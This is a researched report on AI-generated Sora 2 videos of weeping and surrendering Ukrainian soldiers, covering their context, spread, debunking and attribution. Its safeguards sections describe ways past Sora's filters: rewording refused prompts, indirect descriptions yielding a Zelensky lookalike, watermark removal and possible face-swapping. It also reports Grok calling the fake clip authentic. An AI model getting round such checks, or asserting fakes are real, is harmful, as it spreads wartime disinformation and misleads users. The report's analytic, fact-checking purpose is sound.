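# The Sora-generated videos of weeping and surrendering Ukrainian soldiers, November 2025

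## Autumn 2025: the battle for Pokrovsk, Ukraine's draft and the release of Sora 2

In early November 2025, AI-generated videos of weeping Ukrainian conscripts and surrendering Ukrainian units drew millions of views on social media and spread in at least 13 languages on X alone, as Myth Detector noted in *How Sora-Generated Videos Are Used to Discredit Ukrainian Soldiers*. Many carried the logo of Sora 2, a video generator that the American company OpenAI had released on 30 September. Fact-checkers soon showed that the videos were fake.

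Both kinds of scene had some connection to the news that autumn. Ukraine was losing the city of Pokrovsk, where the surrenders supposedly took place, and thousands of Ukrainians had complained about how recruitment officers treated them.

### The battle for Pokrovsk

Pokrovsk, in the eastern region of Donetsk, had about 60,000 inhabitants before the war, most of whom had long since fled. Its roads and railway made it valuable. Hubenko (2025) explained in *Ukraine*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, that Russia could use the city as a base for an advance on Kramatorsk and Sloviansk, the two largest cities in the region still in Ukrainian hands. Capturing Pokrovsk would also be Russia's biggest gain since Avdiivka fell in early 2024. Myth Detector pointed out that Ukraine also had an economic reason to hold the city, since a nearby mine produced the coking coal that the country's steel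 industry needs.

Russian troops first reached the outskirts of Pokrovsk in late autumn 2024, and the city's defence began to break down a year later. The Kyiv Independent's *What we know now about the 'encirclement' of Ukraine's Pokrovsk* (2025) describes Russian infantry slipping through thinly held lines in the south and appearing kilometres behind the presumed front line. On 27 October, Ukraine's General Staff admitted that around 200 Russian soldiers were inside the city. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the same day that the attackers outnumbered the defenders eight to one.

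Around this time, Vladimir Putin claimed that Russian forces had encircled Pokrovsk and Kupiansk, a city in the Kharkiv region. He offered to cease fire for a few hours so that journalists could enter and talk to the soldiers he said were trapped. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, answered on 30 October that the claims "do not correspond to reality", and on 1 November he again denied any encirclement or blockade, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia claims HUR special forces raid in embattled Pokrovsk thwarted, Ukraine denies* (2025).

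On 5 November, Russia's defence ministry said that the Ukrainian units in both cities could save themselves only by "voluntary surrender", Teterevleva and Faulconbridge reported for Reuters. Ukraine denied any mass surrender and said that its troops were fighting back. In *Fact Check*, Malashenko (2025) cited that denial to rebut a post on X, also from 5 November, which claimed that thousands of soldiers were surrendering in Pokrovsk and offered three of the surrender clips as proof.

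The evidence favours Kyiv on the narrow question of encirclement. Battlefield maps on 5 November still showed the Russian pincers a few kilometres apart. The Ukrainian mapping group Deep State had put the gap at about three kilometres at the end of October, although its markings were based on sightings of isolated Russian soldiers and did not show who controlled the ground. On 16 November Russian forces were still "attempting to complete" the encirclement, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 16, 2025* (2025).

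Russia's wider claim, that the city was falling, was much nearer the truth. Sexton (2025) reported in *Ukraine* that Kyiv acknowledged the situation had become difficult. Moscow announced the capture of Pokrovsk on 1 December. Ukraine denied that too, but the next day a senior NATO official put Russian control at over 95%, according to DW's *Heavy fighting for Pokrovsk* (2025). Euromaidan Press reported in *ISW* (2026) that by February 2026 the Institute for the Study of War judged that Russia appeared to have taken the city, and that analysts had seen no Ukrainian forces operating there since late January. Nobody had documented a mass surrender in the week when the surrender clips appeared, but given the state of the battle, one was not hard to imagine.

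### The draft

The crying-conscript clip, the most shared of the videos, played on worry about the draft. In it, a supposed soldier of 23 weeps and says he has been mobilised and is going to Chasiv Yar, another front-line town.

Ukraine could not legally have drafted him at 23. It lowered the minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 on 3 April 2024 to refill its depleted ranks, as Arhirova and Kullab (2024) reported in *Ukraine drops its conscription age to 25 to replenish huge troop shortfall*. The upper limit was 60. Men aged 18 to 24 could join only as volunteers, and in February 2025 the government began offering them a one-year contract with a salary and bonuses. By April only several hundred had signed, according to an official in the president's office cited by Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien in *Viral video of crying Ukrainian soldier sent to front lines is fake*.

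The complaints about coercive recruitment were real, however. Dmytro Lubinets, the Ukrainian parliament's human rights ombudsman, received 18 complaints about enlistment officers in 2022, 514 in 2023, 3,312 in 2024 and 6,127 in 2025. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian ombudsman gets over 6,000 complaints against enlistment officers in 2025* lists unlawful detention in enlistment offices, superficial medical examinations, mishandled deferrals and the confiscation of belongings as the most common kinds. Almost 5,000 of the 2025 complaints had arrived by 29 October, days before the videos appeared, according to Censor.NET's *Number of complaints about violations by TCR is growing* (2025). These are counts of complaints, not proven violations, but Lubinets called them evidence of a "systemic crisis".

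Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, had also been receiving reports, some alleging torture and death during recruitment. In his *Memorandum on human rights elements for peace in Ukraine* (2025), he accepted that Ukraine is entitled to recruit soldiers lawfully, but called the reports alarming and urged the authorities to investigate.

The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2026), published some months after the videos, gives the fullest account. The Commission examined reports from 14 regions and interviewed 75 people, including men liable for service, military personnel, relatives and lawyers. In the cases it examined, police and recruitment officers had apprehended men, ignored the rules on detention and rushed them through a medical board into a military unit. The men said that officers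 took their phones and did not let them call a lawyer. Some boards ignored earlier diagnoses that had made men unfit to serve. Conscientious objectors reported the worst treatment, including beatings, mock executions and confinement in pits. Courts can take months to rule on whether a mobilisation was legal, and even if they find it illegal, the man generally stays in the army.

Seventy-five interviews cannot show how common this treatment was. The Commission also interviewed 85 deserters from the Russian army and found signs of "widespread and systematic" violence by commanders, a description it did not apply to Ukrainian recruitment. But Lubinets was still describing arbitrary detention and physical abuse by Ukrainian recruitment staff in July 2026, according to ZMINA's *Illegal detentions and broken ribs* (2026).

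Neither O'Flaherty nor the Commission listed the drafting of men under 25 among the abuses. The crying-conscript clip wrongly presented a 23-year-old as a draftee, an error few viewers outside Ukraine would have recognized. Viewers who had only heard that Ukrainian recruiters sometimes take men by force had little reason to doubt the clip.

### Sora 2 and its safeguards

OpenAI showed its first Sora model in February 2024. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI announced that the new version added synchronised dialogue and sound effects. The clips of crying conscripts depended on that speech. A user typed a short description and received a ten-second video, typically in under five minutes, according to *OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025), an analysis for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. Sora 2 came with a TikTok-style social app. The app was free within "generous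 limits" and at first open only to invited users in the United States and Canada, according to The Star's *OpenAI launches Sora 2 with TikTok-style app* (2025). People downloaded it a million times in five days.

On the day it released Sora 2, OpenAI described its safeguards in a short statement, *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), and in the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). A system card describes a model's risks and the tests its developer has run.

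Before generating a video, OpenAI's system screened the user's text and any uploaded image with classifiers, which are programs trained to sort content into categories. It rejected the request if the classifiers flagged a breach of OpenAI's policies. If a request passed, a second layer scanned the finished video's frames, a transcript of its audio and a text description of the scene. This layer, which included a separate AI model that OpenAI had trained to reason about its content rules, could withhold the video from the user.

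Other rules concerned people's likenesses. They barred Sora from making videos of public figures from a text prompt. They also required it to block videos of any real person who had not consented through a cameo, the feature (later called "characters") that let users put their own likeness into videos and decide who else could use it. OpenAI restricted uploads of all video and of images showing photorealistic people, which made it harder to animate a stranger's photograph. These rules protected identifiable people and did not cover a wholly invented soldier.

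The remaining measures were meant to show where a video had come from, not to stop anyone from making it. Videos downloaded from the Sora app or website carried a visible watermark, a Sora logo that moved around the frame. OpenAI promised this for all outputs "at launch", but may later have removed it for some subscribers. Around 11 October, some subscribers to the paid ChatGPT Pro plan reported that videos they had made from text no longer had the logo, according to Roboin Blog (2025), a small site that found no announcement from OpenAI about it. Each file also contained C2PA metadata, a signed record of its origin that takes special software to read. OpenAI also kept internal search tools that could trace an image or a sound back to Sora, by its own account "with high accuracy". Only OpenAI could run those searches, so a person scrolling past a clip on a phone had little besides the logo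 to identify it as a Sora video.

### What OpenAI tested

For the system card, OpenAI measured how well the second layer, the check on finished videos, caught forbidden material. Testers wrote thousands of adversarial prompts, designed to draw out content the rules forbid. OpenAI ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which tries to carry out any request, so that there would be forbidden videos to catch. It then graded the results and turned them into an automated test that measured the share of unsafe videos the filters blocked and the share of harmless videos they let through.

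| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos let through |
|---|---|---|
| Violent or gory scenes | 95.10% | 97.00% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, no user's likeness involved | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Adult nudity or sexual content that uses someone's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |

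The category closest to the Ukrainian videos is political persuasion, where the filters caught 95.52% of violating videos, the second lowest rate of the six, and missed about one in 22. The prompt check would have stopped some of these requests earlier, so the whole system may have done better. OpenAI's card does not give the number of prompts in each category or explain what makes political persuasion a violation, and it is unclear whether a video of a weeping conscript would count.

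A filter like this also has to block repeated attempts. If it blocks each attempt with a probability of 0.9552, independently of the others, the chance that it blocks ten in a row is 0.9552 to the tenth power, or about 0.63. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore about 37%.

The 37% figure is crude because it assumes that one person's attempts are independent. The same request sent ten times will tend to get the same result, which makes 37% too high, but someone who rewords the request after each refusal may do better than 37%. The 95.52% block rate is also an average over a set of deliberately difficult prompts, so the rate for any particular prompt may differ. The calculation is useful only as a reminder that a block rate that sounds high for a single attempt is much less reassuring over ten.

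More important for this case, the table has no category for deception. OpenAI conceded in the card that some deceptive content is "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers", and said that its provenance measures (the watermark, the metadata and the search tools) were meant to reduce that risk further. A scene of soldiers walking out with their hands up could belong to a war film. It becomes deceptive when somebody posts it as news from Pokrovsk, after the video has already passed through the filters.

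### NewsGuard's test

An outside test of this weakness appeared on 17 October, about three weeks before the soldier videos spread. Two NewsGuard analysts chose 20 false claims that had circulated between 24 September and 10 October, excluding any about named public officials because Sora was supposed to refuse them. They entered each claim as a plain statement and, if Sora refused, tried up to two rewordings.

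Sora produced videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them at the first attempt. Five of the claims came from Russian influence operations, including three that alleged fraud in Moldova's elections, and Sora made videos for all five. Most of the 16 videos imitated news broadcasts, while others showed the invented event directly, as the soldier videos later did. Sora refused the other four claims, two about medicine, one about the National Guard pepper-spraying protesters and one about an attack on a British synagogue. Rubinson and Chomnalez could not tell why it refused these claims but not the others.

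Twenty claims are too small a sample to establish 80% as Sora's general failure rate. The result also does not contradict the system card, because OpenAI had measured how often its filters caught videos in six forbidden categories, and a false report about a ballot or an airline passenger may not fall into any of them.

The analysts also tested Sora's other safeguards and found that free online tools could remove the watermark, leaving only a slight blur. Sora applied its ban on depicting public figures when they named Zelensky, but an indirect description once produced a man who resembled him. The same request failed on several accounts a few days later, which may mean that OpenAI had blocked the workaround. A company spokesman, Niko Felix, told NewsGuard that OpenAI's policies prohibit misleading others through impersonation, scams or fraud and that the company acts when it detects misuse.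 He did not answer the question about removing the watermark.

NewsGuard identified three Sora videos from early October that users shared as evidence of police detaining and pepper-spraying Antifa protesters. The videos drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok, and many of the people who shared or commented on them seemed to think they were real, even though the Sora logo had not been removed.

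## 2 to 12 November 2025: the videos and how far they spread

The soldier videos began to circulate about a month after the Antifa clips. The earliest posts that fact-checkers have dated are from 2 November, and within ten days videos of both weeping conscripts and surrendering units were on TikTok, Facebook and X.

### The crying-conscript clip

The supposed conscript is a young man in a helmet in the back of a military vehicle, with a Ukrainian flag on his forearm. DW's *Videos of crying Ukrainian soldiers are fake* (2025) translates his plea after the words about Chasiv Yar as "Help me, I don't want to die. I'm only 23." According to Simonovska's *Crying "Ukrainian soldiers" created with artificial intelligence*, the clip consists of two pieces joined together, one four seconds long and the other ten, and neither had a visible Sora watermark.

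Fact-checkers disagree about which language he speaks. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien heard Ukrainian, although language experts told them his pronunciation of "Chasiv Yar" was unnatural. Malashenko heard Russian (*Video Does NOT Show Real Ukrainian Soldier Crying And Begging For Help*, 2026).

Sources similarly disagree about the language of the crying and surrendering soldier videos in general. The Kyiv Independent's *AI soldiers* describes most of them as Ukrainian-language. NBC News' December report, *As war with Russia drags on, ultrarealistic AI videos*, found Ukrainian in only eight of the 21 videos it counted and Russian in most of the others. NBC's figure is better evidence because it rests on a count, but the two outlets probably looked at different sets of clips. Foreign viewers relied on subtitles whichever language the soldiers spoke.

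### From @fantomoko to Facebook and X

The earliest known source of the clip is @fantomoko, an anonymous TikTok account that no longer exists. The date of the original upload is unknown. *The Ukrainian soldier who cries because he is forced to go* (2025), an analysis by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, dates the first copies on X to 2 November, so the TikTok version had presumably appeared by then.

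On 3 November a Russian-speaking Facebook user posted a copy that still had the name "fantomoko" on it, according to Myth Detector's *Video Fabrication Is Circulating, Falsely Showing a 23-Year-Old Ukrainian Soldier Crying*. Malashenko found a Facebook copy from the same day, possibly the same post, on a profile that listed Moscow as the current city. Anyone can list any city on a profile, so this is weak evidence of where the poster was.

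Reporters who saw the account or saved copies of it found dozens of similar clips. Most showed men in Ukrainian uniform crying in military vehicles, and one man wept tears of blood. Some clips carried the visible watermark. Myth Detector noted that on 4 November the account also had videos of people in uniform with Russian flag patches, and one of a man holding a Ukrainian flag near the Kremlin.

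Several of the clips used the face of Aleksei Gubanov, a Russian streamer living in New York. In one, which NBC News reviewed, the figure says in Russian that a draft commission sent him and others there and that they are now being taken to Pokrovsk. He then calls out for his mother. On 5 November, a Georgian-language Facebook account posted another @fantomoko clip, in which a weeping man in glasses asks viewers to share the video. According to Myth Detector's *The Video in Which a Ukrainian Soldier Asks for Help Is AI-Generated*, the user wrote that "the clown", apparently Zelensky, was forcing young people to war.

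Such videos commonly spread this way. Sensity AI, a company that detects AI-generated media, later studied a larger batch of fake frontline footage. *Deepfakes of frontline Ukrainian soldiers aim to undermine morale* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) summarises the company's findings that new or anonymous accounts typically upload a video to TikTok or Telegram, and that other accounts repost it on X, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube once it attracts views and comments.

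The @fantomoko account was gone by 7 November 2025, but copies of the crying-conscript clip were still circulating a year later. On 27 August 2026 an X account posted it again with a German caption about rich Ukrainians buying their way out of the draft. Full Fact's *Video compilation includes fake video of crying Ukrainian soldier shared on Facebook* (2026) reported its return to Facebook in September, and Станимирова (2026) rebutted it for the Bulgarian site Factcheck.bg on 25 November in *Това видео с украински войник, който плаче, е създадено с изкуствен интелект*.

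### The surrender clips

The surrender clips were on TikTok by 4 November. That day the Center for Countering Disinformation (CCD), a body under Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, warned of fake videos of a mass surrender near Pokrovsk. Most of the videos had foreign-language captions, according to UNN's *A wave of fake AI videos about Ukrainian soldiers 'surrendering' is spreading*. The 4 November date comes from press reports collected in the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Spread Disinformation About Ukrainian Military Surrender* (2025).

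The X post about thousands of surrendering soldiers followed the next day, with three of these clips. Malashenko (2025), in *Sora Videos Of Ukrainian Soldiers Surrendering In Pokrovsk*, described each of them:

- In the first, several soldiers approach the Russians with a white flag and beg for their lives in oddly high-pitched Russian. They say that they have no weapons and want to live, that they have realised "this is all pointless", and they ask the people of Russia to forgive them.
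- The second shows more men in uniform, with no national symbols, ranks or unit badges.
- In the third, a line of men stand with their hands behind their heads while male voices behind the camera shout at them in Russian to move. "Faster! Walk, Petro!" one shouts, but nobody walks.

All three videos carried the Sora watermark, which was easier to see at a larger size. In the first, the supposed Ukrainians apologize and concede that they were wrong to fight at all. Soldiers who were really surrendering would be unlikely to deliver such a neat political message.

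Other videos combined surrender and tears. GADMO's *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* (2026), an investigation by the news agency AFP for a German-Austrian fact-checking network, describes a ten-second clip of soldiers lined up in muddy fields, weeping with their hands to their heads. AFP had seen such footage since early November. Truthmeter.mk's *Without evidence and with an AI-generated video, it is claimed* describes a similar Facebook clip, also with the Sora watermark, posted with the claim that the Ukrainian army was beginning to surrender en masse.

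In another video, supposedly wounded men leave Pokrovsk, one of them walking easily with his leg in a cast. Myth Detector noted that at least one person who uploaded the video admitted in the description that it was AI-generated. Fact-checkers in several countries still had to rebut it.

The claimed number of prisoners soon grew. On 11 and 12 November, a single Facebook account published 12 posts claiming that 47,000 or 50,000 Ukrainians had surrendered in Pokrovsk, nearly the city's entire pre-war population. Myth Detector's *Reports and footage claiming that Ukrainian soldiers were captured in Pokrovsk* points out that neither army had ever mentioned figures that large.

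The posts mixed several kinds of material:

- A video with the Sora watermark showed armed Russians moving dozens of prisoners along, and another AI-generated video showed hundreds of captives.
- A real video from March 2022 had acquired a Vietnamese caption about 700 Ukrainians laying down their arms near Pokrovsk.
- A collage of six older pictures included at least three of men whom Ukraine had captured while they were fighting for Russia.
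- A video of soldiers moving through fog on motorcycles and other vehicles was recent, and Reuters had confirmed that it showed Pokrovsk.

The motorcycle video made the bundle harder to dismiss, because a viewer who checked only that video would have found that its location was right. It showed troops moving but did not show a surrender.

Also on 12 November, the CCD reported a new TikTok series in which AI-generated soldiers spoke of a "catastrophic situation" on several parts of the front, according to Espreso's *Russia floods TikTok with AI fakes of Ukrainian troops claiming 'catastrophe'* (2025).

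### Counting the views

The most detailed figures are for the videos of crying soldiers. DW found that most of the dozens of near-identical videos on @fantomoko had only a few thousand views each. Four of them had at least 5.2 million views in total, which was almost all of the account's reach.

Maldita.es sampled 25 X posts that shared the crying-conscript clip or referred to it. By 5 November, the posts had more than five million views in total. The most viewed, in Hungarian, had almost two million. A post by Agencia Venezuela News, a Venezuelan site that regularly shares Russian disinformation, had passed 710,000 in two days. These two posts accounted for about half of the total, and the other 23 averaged roughly 100,000 views each.

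AFP's *As Ukraine battles for key city, pro-Russian accounts wage AI war* gives a broader figure of "millions of views" for dozens of videos, both crying and surrendering. The main counts are these:

| Source | What it counted | Views |
|---|---|---|
| DW, 10 November | Most popular clip on @fantomoko | Over 2.1 million |
| DW, 10 November | Next three clips on @fantomoko | Over 1.5 million for one, over 800,000 each for two |
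| Maldita.es, 5 November | 25 X posts about the crying-conscript clip | Over 5 million |
| Maldita.es, 5 November | The Hungarian post among those 25 | Almost 2 million |
| Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 7 November | A Hungarian version of the clip | 1.8 million |
| DW, 10 November | A Hungarian X post of the clip | At least 1.8 million |
| AFP, November | One deleted TikTok account | Several million |

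Adding these figures together would be a mistake. The three Hungarian figures almost certainly describe the same post, which is already included in Maldita's five million. The TikTok account in AFP's report, which also had more than 300,000 likes, may well be @fantomoko, in which case DW had already counted its views.

The TikTok and X figures count different views, so a total of more than ten million for the crying soldiers on the two platforms is defensible. But the TikTok figure covers several clips and the X figure only one, and anyone who saw the conscript clip on both platforms, or watched it twice, is counted more than once. Maldita also did not count every post on X. DW found that users had posted the clip hundreds of times across social media. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the surrender clips.

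### What helped the clip on X

Seven of the ten most viral posts in Maldita's sample came from accounts with a blue tick. The tick once meant that X had verified the owner's identity, but anyone can now buy one. Some users may still have taken it as a sign of reliability, although Maldita did not test this.

X's main corrective is Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts they think are misleading. On 5 November, 19 of the 25 posts had no visible note, but four of the five posts with the greatest impact did have one, including the Hungarian post, which accounted for well over a third of the views in the sample. The notes could only help people who saw the posts after the notes appeared, and Maldita's figures do not show when that was.

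Agencia Venezuela News had put its own logo in the corner of the video it posted, and later posts in Spanish, especially those for Latin American audiences, reused that version. A viewer in Mexico or Argentina could therefore see what looked like news agency footage, with nothing on it to suggest it was made with Sora.

Some users asked whether the clip was real, and X's chatbot, Grok, misled them. Maldita found more than 15 replies in several languages in which Grok treated the clip as authentic, some posted hours after fact-checkers had published their findings. In Spanish, it told a user who had only asked for a translation that the video appeared authentic because it fitted patterns of forced recruitment. In Italian, it denied that the clip was AI-generated. In English, it cited the "amateur style, TikTok watermark, and unpolished speech" as reasons to believe the clip was real.

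Fact-checkers used the TikTok watermark to trace the clip to @fantomoko and find its other fakes. Maldita did not count Grok's correct answers, so the 15 replies can't be used to calculate an error rate, but they show that asking the chatbot was an unreliable way to check the clip at the time.

### Beyond X

Maldita reported at least 13 languages on X but named only 11: German, Czech, Spanish, French, Dutch, Hungarian, English, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Polish. Other fact-checkers found the same clip with Greek and Turkish captions and in posts in Russian and Georgian, which brings the named languages to 15 across all platforms.

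AFP found the wider set of soldier videos on Instagram, Telegram, Facebook and X, in posts written in languages including Romanian and Bulgarian. It also found them on the website of a Russian weekly and in a Serbian tabloid.

EDMO's *Pro-Russian and xenophobic disinformation are relying more and more on generative-AI* (2025), a brief from the EU-funded network of fact-checkers, ranks the videos among the four most widely circulated false stories in the European Union in November. The ranking is based on a questionnaire answered by 32 organisations, so it measures what fact-checkers in many countries repeatedly encountered, and only indirectly how many people saw the videos.

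### The effect on viewers

A view means only that a video played or a post appeared on a screen, whether or not the viewer believed it or paid attention. But there is good evidence that some people believed the videos. Myth Detector concluded from comments and shares that Facebook users took the weeping man in glasses for a real soldier, and its later overview found that users also took clips that still showed the Sora logo for real. Gubanov gave NBC News his own estimate that tens of thousands of users, perhaps hundreds of thousands, had left condolences for the supposed soldiers and vented their anger at Ukraine's leaders. Commenters are a small part of an audience, though, and more strongly moved than most viewers.

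No published study appears to have measured whether the videos changed anyone's view of the war or any soldier's willingness to fight. The OECD entry classes the episode as an incident that directly harmed communities by undermining trust and morale, but the classification is AI-generated and draws on press reports, which mostly describe what the videos were meant to do.

Researchers who commented were more cautious. Carole Grimaud of Aix-Marseille University told AFP that repetition might shift people's perceptions. AFP noted that the impact of a fake video is difficult to measure. Francesco Cavalli of Sensity told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that the danger lies less in any one clip than in thousands of them gradually eroding trust in what people see. This is plausible but very hard to test, and his company sells detection of such videos.

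The closest thing to polling evidence of the videos' effect is a Kyiv International Institute of Sociology survey that NBC News quoted in December. About 75% of Ukrainians categorically rejected Russia's proposals for ending the war, and 62% were willing to endure it for as long as necessary, so morale had evidently not collapsed. But the survey cannot separate the effect of the videos from that of other events, including the loss of most of Pokrovsk. It also covered only Ukrainians, while many of the most viewed posts addressed Hungarians, Germans and Latin Americans.

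## November 2025 to January 2026: how the videos were shown to be fake, and who may have made them

By 10 November, fact-checkers in Italy, Spain, Germany and elsewhere had declared the crying-conscript clip a fake. They gave many reasons, some much stronger than others. Some are evidence that software generated the video, while others show only that its story is untrue, which would also be the case if an actor had played the conscript.

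### The crying-conscript clip

The best evidence that the clip is fake is that it first appeared on @fantomoko, an account with dozens of similar videos, some with the Sora logo. A real conscript's plea is unlikely to have first appeared there. Open, an Italian fact-checking site, took screenshots of the account while it still existed, and Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien found the same account by searching for stills from the clip.

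The evidence linking the clip to the account is good but not perfect. Early copies of the clip carried the account's name, and DW published a screenshot of the account's page that includes a video with the same face. Malashenko, who returned to the case in August 2026, found a saved copy of the page that had several Sora logos but not this exact clip.

An account full of fakes could still contain one real video, so the footage itself also needs checking. The most telling flaws are changes that real objects don't undergo. Full Fact's *Fake video of Ukrainian soldier crying circulates online* points to the camouflage pattern on the man's sleeve, which shifts slightly as he lifts his hands to his face, and to a black button on his helmet, which changes from a flat shape to a sharp edge. Myth Detector saw teardrops disappear near his lips and some of his teeth vanish as he spoke. Video compression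 can smear small details, so one such glitch would not be enough to show the video is fake, but several within a few seconds are hard to explain unless it is synthetic.

DW ran a facial recognition search on the man in the video and found a streamer from St Petersburg who calls himself Kussia88. Open and Myth Detector made the same match. Ukraine's CCD also stated that the face belonged to a Russian citizen, though the Kyiv Independent noted that it gave no further details. If the match is right, the man is not a Ukrainian conscript. The match alone does not show that AI was involved, because a streamer can film himself in a costume. It is evidence of AI only when combined with the flaws in the picture and the account's other videos, which used other people's faces in the same scene.

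AI detectors, programs that estimate how likely it is that AI generated a piece of media, all pointed the same way:

| Detector | Who reported the result | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensity | Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, November 2025 | Videos on @fantomoko | Made with Sora, logo removed afterwards |
| Hive Moderation | Kyiv Independent, November 2025 | Crying-conscript clip | Picture and sound both made with Sora |
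| Sightengine | Malashenko, August 2026 | The same clip, inside a 59-second compilation | 99% likely to be AI-generated |
| Sightengine | Malashenko, August 2026 | A second weeping soldier in that compilation | 92% likely to be AI-generated |

These percentages are the software's own scores, and neither the Kyiv Independent nor Malashenko gives an error rate for the tool on videos of this kind. The reliability of a flag also depends on how many of the videos being checked are AI-generated. In a hypothetical case, a detector catches 95% of AI-generated videos and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. If half the videos a newsroom checks are AI-generated, a flagged video is AI-generated 95% of the time. If only one in ten is, the figure drops to about 68%, because there are more real videos to flag wrongly. A flag from even a mediocre detector would be convincing for a clip from an account like @fantomoko,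 but much of the reason would be what was already known about the account.

Many fact-checkers found the helmet persuasive, but it deserves less weight than they gave it. Giorgio Patrini, Sensity's chief executive, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that the side rail and screws were in the wrong places for a military model and that the helmet had no velcro panels. A Ukrainian soldier they consulted thought the headset cable looked odd. Open found that the helmet resembled one sold for airsoft, a game played with replica guns, but had extra parts with no clear purpose. Those parts suggest a generated image, but an actor or a real soldier short of equipment could have bought an airsoft helmet.

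The unreadable name patch probably appears in a different video from the viral clip of the crying conscript. Maldita.es, relaying Open's analysis, lists the lettering on the uniform among the viral clip's faults, but Sensity found the pseudo-Cyrillic lettering (Latin letters that look vaguely Cyrillic) in "another video" from @fantomoko. Myth Detector describes an illegible surname patch on the weeping man in glasses. Garbled writing is common in AI-generated pictures, so it is a good reason to distrust the account, but it is only indirect evidence about the crying-conscript clip.

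Ukraine's draft age is 25, so the caption's claim that it conscripts men of 23 is false. The draft age doesn't show that the video was made with AI, because a real man could have lied about his age.

The remaining item on the list, the supposedly unnatural pronunciation of "Chasiv Yar", is the weakest. If the man is speaking Russian, as Malashenko believed, there is no reason to expect a Ukrainian pronunciation, and many Ukrainians speak Russian as their first language.

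Taken together, the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt that the clip is AI-generated.

### The surrender clips

The surrender clips were easier to expose because all three in the X post of 5 November carried the Sora logo. Someone could add the logo to real footage, but a person trying to pass the footage off as news would have good reason not to.

The videos themselves contained errors. Some of the men in the first two had no faces, and the first opened with the sound of heavy breathing while everyone in the frame stood still. In the third, a man wore the Ukrainian flag upside down on his forearm, with the blue on top only if he raised his hands. Malashenko looked through public photographs of Ukrainian soldiers and found none with the flag and coat of arms below the elbow. Soldiers usually wear these patches on the upper arm. The missing faces are much stronger evidence of AI than the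 misplaced flag, which could also be a careless costume maker's mistake.

The generator seems to have had particular difficulty with crowds. In another surrender video, Myth Detector found that the number of raised hands did not match the number of people and that some hands had more than five fingers. An AI-detection tool rated that video as very likely AI-generated. In the ten-second clip of weeping men in muddy fields, AFP, investigating for GADMO, spotted an apparently headless soldier jumping into the air in the background.

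None of this could establish whether Ukrainian troops were surrendering somewhere else in Pokrovsk, a question that only reporting from the battlefield could answer.

### Was it Sora 2?

Proof that a video is AI-generated does not identify the program that made it. The Sora logo identifies it for the three surrender clips. The crying-conscript clip had no Sora logo, so the case that Sora made it rests on the detectors and on the other videos it circulated with.

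Hive Moderation attributed the clip to Sora, while Sensity's finding, as Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien reported it, concerned the account's videos in general. Neither result specifies a version, but two details are consistent with Sora 2. Hive also attributed the sound to Sora, and synchronised speech was new in Sora 2. The longer of the clip's two pieces lasts ten seconds, the length of a standard Sora 2 video at the time, though other generators make short clips too.

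At least half of the 21 videos that NBC News examined carried the Sora logo. AFP concluded that most of the supposed phone footage from the front appeared to come from Sora 2, but noted that people also used other tools, such as Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro. The crying-conscript clip therefore probably came from Sora 2, though this is less certain than its being AI-generated. OpenAI could presumably settle the matter with its internal search tools. It told AFP that it had investigated, but gave no details.

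### The borrowed faces

Fact-checkers have identified three streamers whose faces appeared in the @fantomoko videos: Kussia88, another Russian streamer known as T2X2, and Aleksei Gubanov, an exiled critic of Vladimir Putin.

Gubanov, who opposes the war, told DW that he had "absolutely no connection" to the videos and that somebody had made them without his consent. He also posted a YouTube video to say that the weeping soldier was not him, and warned his audience that the clips helped Russian propaganda.

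When people suggested on social media that Kussia88 was involved, he joked on Telegram that "the Twitter crowd have finally learned what 'delivery' means", streaming slang that DW explains as finally joining the hype. After Swedish television reported on the borrowed faces, he joked that he had become a "hero" of the story. He had not answered DW's request for comment by the time it published, and AFP found that he had neither confirmed nor clearly denied direct involvement.

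His sarcasm is not evidence that he took part. Streamers with more than a million followers joke about most things, and the same account used the faces of at least two other men, one of them demonstrably against his will. His history is not clear evidence either way. He does not usually comment on the war, according to a Ukrainian database of celebrities' positions cited by DW. The Russian authorities once reprimanded him for mocking the children of mobilised soldiers, and he reportedly then apologised on video in front of a Russian flag.

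How the faces got past Sora's ban on depicting real people without their consent remains unexplained. There are several possibilities:

- The maker may have described or named the streamers in a text prompt. NewsGuard had obtained a man resembling Zelensky by describing him indirectly. With the first version of Sora, TechCrunch's reporters produced a likeness of the streamer Pokimane from a prompt that included her name, as Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI's Sora Is Generating Videos of Real People*, recounts. But that was an older model with different safeguards.
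- The maker may have found a way to upload a photograph or a video still despite the restrictions.
- Somebody may have registered a streamer's likeness as a cameo. Gubanov's statement rules out his consent, though not an impostor.
- The maker may have generated an anonymous soldier in Sora and replaced the face with another program.

The last possibility would mean that Sora's rule on likenesses had not failed. There is no public evidence favoring any one of the four over the others.

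### The case for a Russian operation

The CCD blamed Russia from the start. In its early November statement about the surrender clips, it said the accounts spreading them showed signs of being a coordinated network created to promote Kremlin narratives among foreign audiences. It argued that the videos were meant to persuade people abroad that Ukraine was losing and that aid was pointless, and to demoralise the population in Ukraine. Kohanets's *Deepfake Blitz* quotes the CCD as calling the story of a mass surrender "part of Russia's information operation". According to UNN, the CCD had earlier recorded a precedent, AI-generated "street polls" in which invented Ukrainians called for peace at any price.

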